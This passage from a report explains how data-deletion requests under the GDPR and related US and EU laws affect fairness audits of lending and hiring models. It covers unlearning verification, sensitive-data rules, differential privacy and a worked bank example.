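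A company could also give an auditor better answers than it gives its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the answers from the official audit channel with those from a second source that the company can't manipulate. The two sources may disagree for innocent reasons, so the auditor needs to know how often they normally do. If 2% of matched answers usually differ, an auditor would expect about 20 differences in 1,000 cases. Finding 40 would be strong evidence of manipulation.

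Models may also change after an audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an owner who tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor estimates the current demographic parity gap, then looks for models of those kinds with the same gap, which the owner could adopt without changing the audit result. An earlier approach required the owner to keep the same predictions for all audited cases, but Ajarra and Basu argue that this rules out almost any meaningful update. However, keeping the same parity gap is a weak protection after a deletion, because a group's selection rate can stay the same while the model makes more mistakes about its members.

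Forgetting is even harder for outsiders to verify. Xue and colleagues report that tests based on a model's behaviour offer no formal guarantee, and that some require access to its parameters. Outsiders can test for forgetting by planting marked examples. Volunteers give the company records that make the model respond unusually to a certain input, ask the company to delete them, and then check whether the response has disappeared. The volunteers have to supply the records before training, and defences against tampering may remove the marks. A company that recognised the marked records could also delete those properly and ignore other people's deletion requests.

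Training logs offer stronger evidence, because an auditor can repeat some of the recorded steps and check that no deleted record was used. However, Xue and colleagues describe attacks in which a company swaps records in the log to make a false history look valid. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can make this much harder, but both add a lot of computation.

The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish more of the figures they already have. For each group, a company could report how many records it removed, how many people it tested and how many predictions about them changed in each direction. An outsider could then recalculate the intervals in the bank's table. For very small groups, the company would have to combine or withhold the counts, because they might reveal who had asked for deletion.

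## Does the law require a new fairness check after deletion, and what data may it use?

Neither the EU's main data protection and AI laws nor New York City's law on hiring software requires a company to repeat a fairness audit just because it has deleted people's records. More general duties can lead to a new check if the deletion makes the model worse for some group, but a company usually has to test the model to find out whether that has happened. Since July 2026, EU law has let companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but it may also require them to delete that data before they need it for a second test.

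### When does a right to deletion reach a trained model?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn consent. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law. The article doesn't mention models, so its reach depends on whether a trained model contains personal data.

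The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that not all models trained on personal data are anonymous, because training can leave information about people "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or getting such data by querying it, is insignificant "for any data subject". The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so the data only has to be deleted from the database. Otherwise, the right to erasure can apply to the model too.

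The EDPB counts membership inference among the attacks that regulators should consider. Because the words "any data subject" include people with unusual records, a hospital can't show that its model is anonymous by reporting an average risk, which can hide highly exposed patients like those in Knolle and colleagues' study.

The EDPB's opinion doesn't specify how companies should remove data from a model. It mentions unlearning only as a possible extra safeguard, for example when someone reports that a model has memorised their details. If a company used the data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The opinion lists factors for choosing a proportionate order, such as the risk to the people concerned and the cost of compliance. The list is open-ended but doesn't include the effect on other members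 of a group.

#### California

California's AB 1008 amended the state's consumer privacy law in 2024. The signed version provides that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", according to IAPP's *New laws in California look to the future of privacy and AI*. A memo from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) lists such systems alongside compressed and encrypted files. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Metaverse Law.

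An earlier draft, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final wording depends on what a system can output, not on what its parameters store. The law seems to cover a chatbot that can recite someone's home address, but it is much less clear whether it covers a model that only approves or rejects loan applicants. Even for chatbots, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* calls it a complex question whether the model itself "contains" the information.

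California's deletion platform for data brokers uses the same definition of personal information, so a broker that has trained a model faces the same uncertainty. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* lists SB 923 as signed. The bill extends the right to delete to more of the information businesses collect. However, California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most consumer loan records.

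#### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in some cases by making companies destroy models. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models built from its users' photographs. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data it had collected unlawfully from children.

These orders punish particular companies, and an individual can't demand one. They also affect fairness differently. If the company trains a replacement from scratch without the unlawful data, any harm to a group is a data-loss effect.

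### Which changes require a new audit?

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, these include systems used in employment and in access to essential services, including credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must look for harmful biases in their data and correct them. But an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for lending, hiring and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

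Once the duties apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

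A provider that describes in its first assessment how it will handle deletion requests could therefore argue that retraining after them is never a substantial modification. If a deletion was unplanned, the provider needs a new assessment only if the deletion affected compliance, but it may have to test the model for bias to find that out. The Commission may clarify this in guidelines, which it was still preparing in June 2026, when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

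Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties. If a private lender puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply to it only after "significant changes" to its design. The European Union doesn't specify whether retraining the same kind of model on fewer records is a change of design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

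The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use. This duty fits gradual deletion better than the rule on substantial modification, because it doesn't depend on a single large change. But it sets no interval for fairness tests and doesn't mention deletion. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

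More immediately, the GDPR requires a company that uses personal data in a high-risk way, as credit scoring usually does, to assess the risks beforehand and review that assessment when the risks change. If the company removes half of one ethnic group's records from the training data, it would have difficulty arguing that the risk of discrimination is the same. If it removes only 1%, it could reasonably decide that the risk hasn't changed. The GDPR sets no threshold for a review and doesn't require any particular fairness test.

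#### New York City's annual audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law doesn't require an earlier audit when data is deleted or the tool is retrained. If an audit takes place in January and the supplier retrains the tool in February after many deletions, the employer can still rely on the January audit until the following January.

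The next audit might not reveal the harm either. It compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnicities or gives them high scores, but not how often the tool is wrong about them. Auditors may also exclude from the comparison any group that makes up less than 2% of the audit data.

### Deletion also removes people from the test

The right to erasure covers personal data wherever a company keeps it, including in test sets and saved predictions. Suppose a bank tests its model on 500 members of group B, and the model is right about 450 of them (90%). Fifty of the 500 then have their data deleted, including 40 the model was right about. That leaves 450 people, and the model was right about 410 of them (91.1%). The model now looks more accurate for group B, although it has not changed.

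The bank can avoid this error by comparing the old and new models only on the 450 people who remain. That requires the old model's prediction for each person, so a saved total of "450 out of 500" isn't enough.

Deletion also makes it harder to know which groups the erased records came from. To record that group B has lost a tenth of its records, the bank has to know the group of each person whose record it erases. It can update a count for each group just before erasing a record. If it never knew people's ethnicity, it can't tell whether the requests came mostly from one ethnic group.

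### What sensitive data may an auditor use?

The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to data on sex or age. The EDPB accepts that companies may use personal data to avoid bias if they state this purpose clearly and other data wouldn't work. To use specially protected data, a company also needs a specific legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent.

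Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added, provides another ground. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, well before the high-risk duties apply. It lets providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) process this data when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
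- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, "whichever comes first".
- The company records why it needed the data.

While the law was still a proposal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommended restricting this permission to clearly limited situations. In the final version, the permission for deployers and for providers of systems that aren't high-risk covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. The law also makes clear that they have no duty to look for bias.

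Oddly, the deletion condition can leave a bank that found and corrected a bias with less data for its next test than a bank that found none. If a bank finds a bias in January and corrects it in February, it must then delete the ethnicity data, even if it expects to retrain in June. A bank that found no bias has nothing to correct, so it can keep the data until the retention period ends. The first bank could argue that a bias isn't corrected until later tests confirm it, but Article 4a doesn't settle this. Joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act are due to cover bias detection, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in mid-2026 that they could be final by the end of the year.

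### Testing without keeping group labels

#### Aggregate counts

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a bank can keep totals after it deletes the underlying records. The most useful totals are the counts of changed predictions described earlier, which the bank has to calculate before it deletes the labels. If the bank has only a total from January, it can't match that total with individual results in June, so it needs about four times as many people to detect the same fall in accuracy.

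Removing names does not make a list of individuals anonymous. In a coordinated investigation covering 764 organisations, EDPB (2026) reported that some responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data ineffectively instead of deleting it. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a bank reports that its model rejected 12 of the 30 people in a group. One person then leaves the group, and the bank reports 11 of 29 for the same model. Anyone who knows who left can work out that the model had rejected that person.

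#### Labels held by someone else

A trusted third party could hold the ethnicity data. The bank would send it coded identities, predictions and loan outcomes, and would get back only totals for each group. But the third party would need its own legal ground for holding the data, because Article 4a covers only providers and deployers. A bank that relies on Article 4a can't simply hand its ethnicity labels to an outside auditor. It could run the auditor's code itself and return the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the bank's labels.

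Matching can introduce errors too. If the third party finds 95% of group A but only 80% of group B, perhaps because more of group B have moved house, the results leave out many of the people whom the bank's model may serve worst. The bank must also tell the third party whose data it has deleted, or those people will stay in the test.

#### Inferred labels

US law generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their ethnicity, except for mortgages, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method combines the two:

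$$\Pr[g \mid \text{surname, place}] \propto \Pr[g \mid \text{surname}] \times \Pr[\text{place} \mid g].$$

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and a neighbourhood is home to 2% of group B but only 0.5% of everyone else. For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of belonging to group B is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.02}{0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.005} = 73\%.$$

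Wrong group labels make a group's losses look smaller. In the earlier example, the classifier recognised 80% of group B but also assigned 5% of everyone else to it, so 80 of the 125 people it labelled as group B belonged there. If accuracy falls by three points for group B and stays the same for everyone else, the measured fall among people labelled as group B is 1.9 points. Detecting that fall would take about 1,060 people with the classifier's group B label, compared with about 430 people correctly labelled as group B.

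An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this by dividing the measured fall by 0.64, but this assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the lending model's. If the classifier mostly misses members of group B who live in richer areas, and the lending model treats those people well, the estimate will exaggerate the harm to the group.

Europe's legal limits also apply to sensitive traits inferred from other data, because the EU's top court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals such a trait gets special protection too. New York City doesn't accept inferred labels in its hiring audits.

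#### Statistics with added noise

A bank can also protect its totals with differential privacy. With a privacy setting of $\varepsilon$ (smaller is more private), the standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ to each count. The change in accuracy depends on two counts, right to wrong and wrong to right. In a group of $n$ people, the noise in that change therefore has a standard deviation of

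$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon n}.$$

| Group members in the test | Noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 20 points |
| 30 | 6.7 points | 67 points |

The noise hardly matters for a group of 500 at the weaker setting, but it makes the result useless for a group of 30. Repeated tests also weaken the privacy guarantee. Twelve monthly releases at $\varepsilon = 1$ add up to a total $\varepsilon$ of 12 over the year. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would make the noise in each release 12 times larger, or 4.8 points for the group of 500.

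*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) presents three noisy measures of how strongly an outcome, such as income, depends on a trait, such as sex. One estimates how many records would have to change to make the dataset fair. In tests on five real datasets, the measures stayed close to the values calculated without noise.

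However, these measures describe a dataset, not a model's errors. Retraining and a careless approximate method leave the same retained set, so both would score the same. An auditor could replace the recorded outcomes with the model's predictions, which would show differences in selection rates but still not in accuracy.

### A lender audited in January

Suppose a European bank tests its own credit model in January 2027 and finds no bias. The training data includes 2,000 members of group B, an ethnic minority, and the test set includes another 500. By June, a tenth of the group B members in each set have asked for deletion, which leaves 1,800 in the training data and 450 in the test set.

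The bank must first erase the data of everyone who makes a valid request, normally within a month. This includes their test records and saved predictions. Other laws may require it to keep some loan records, but that doesn't automatically allow it to keep training on them.

It must then decide whether the model itself contains personal data, and document its reasons. The EDPB suggests regulators look at the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters. There is a good case that a logistic regression with 100 parameters, trained on data from 40,000 customers, is anonymous, but a weaker case for a large neural network.

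If the model is anonymous, the bank can keep using it unchanged, and any harm to group B from the deletions will begin only when the bank next retrains. If the model contains personal data, the bank may have to retrain or unlearn now, which could affect the group.

The bank must also review its GDPR risk assessment if the deletions have changed the risk of discrimination. The AI Act doesn't require the bank to repeat the January audit, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

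A prudent bank would still test any retrained or unlearned model before using it. A 10% loss is twice the level suggested earlier as a trigger for a full test. The remaining 450 people are just enough to detect a three-point fall in accuracy if about 5% of predictions change. Losing another tenth would leave 405, which is too few, so the bank should start recruiting replacements now.

The January test found no bias, so the bank may still have its ethnicity labels if it set a retention period that covers the next planned test and recorded why it needed one. If it has deleted them, it can ask the 450 people to state their ethnicity again, with their explicit consent. It can match their answers to the saved January predictions if it kept those under coded identities. Some people won't answer, and those who do may not be typical of the group.

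If the bank instead first put the system into service in January 2028 and the same deletions followed by June, the high-risk duties, including monitoring, would apply from the start. The bank could commit in its first assessment to retesting whenever a group loses 5% of its records, which would also make retraining after deletions a planned change.
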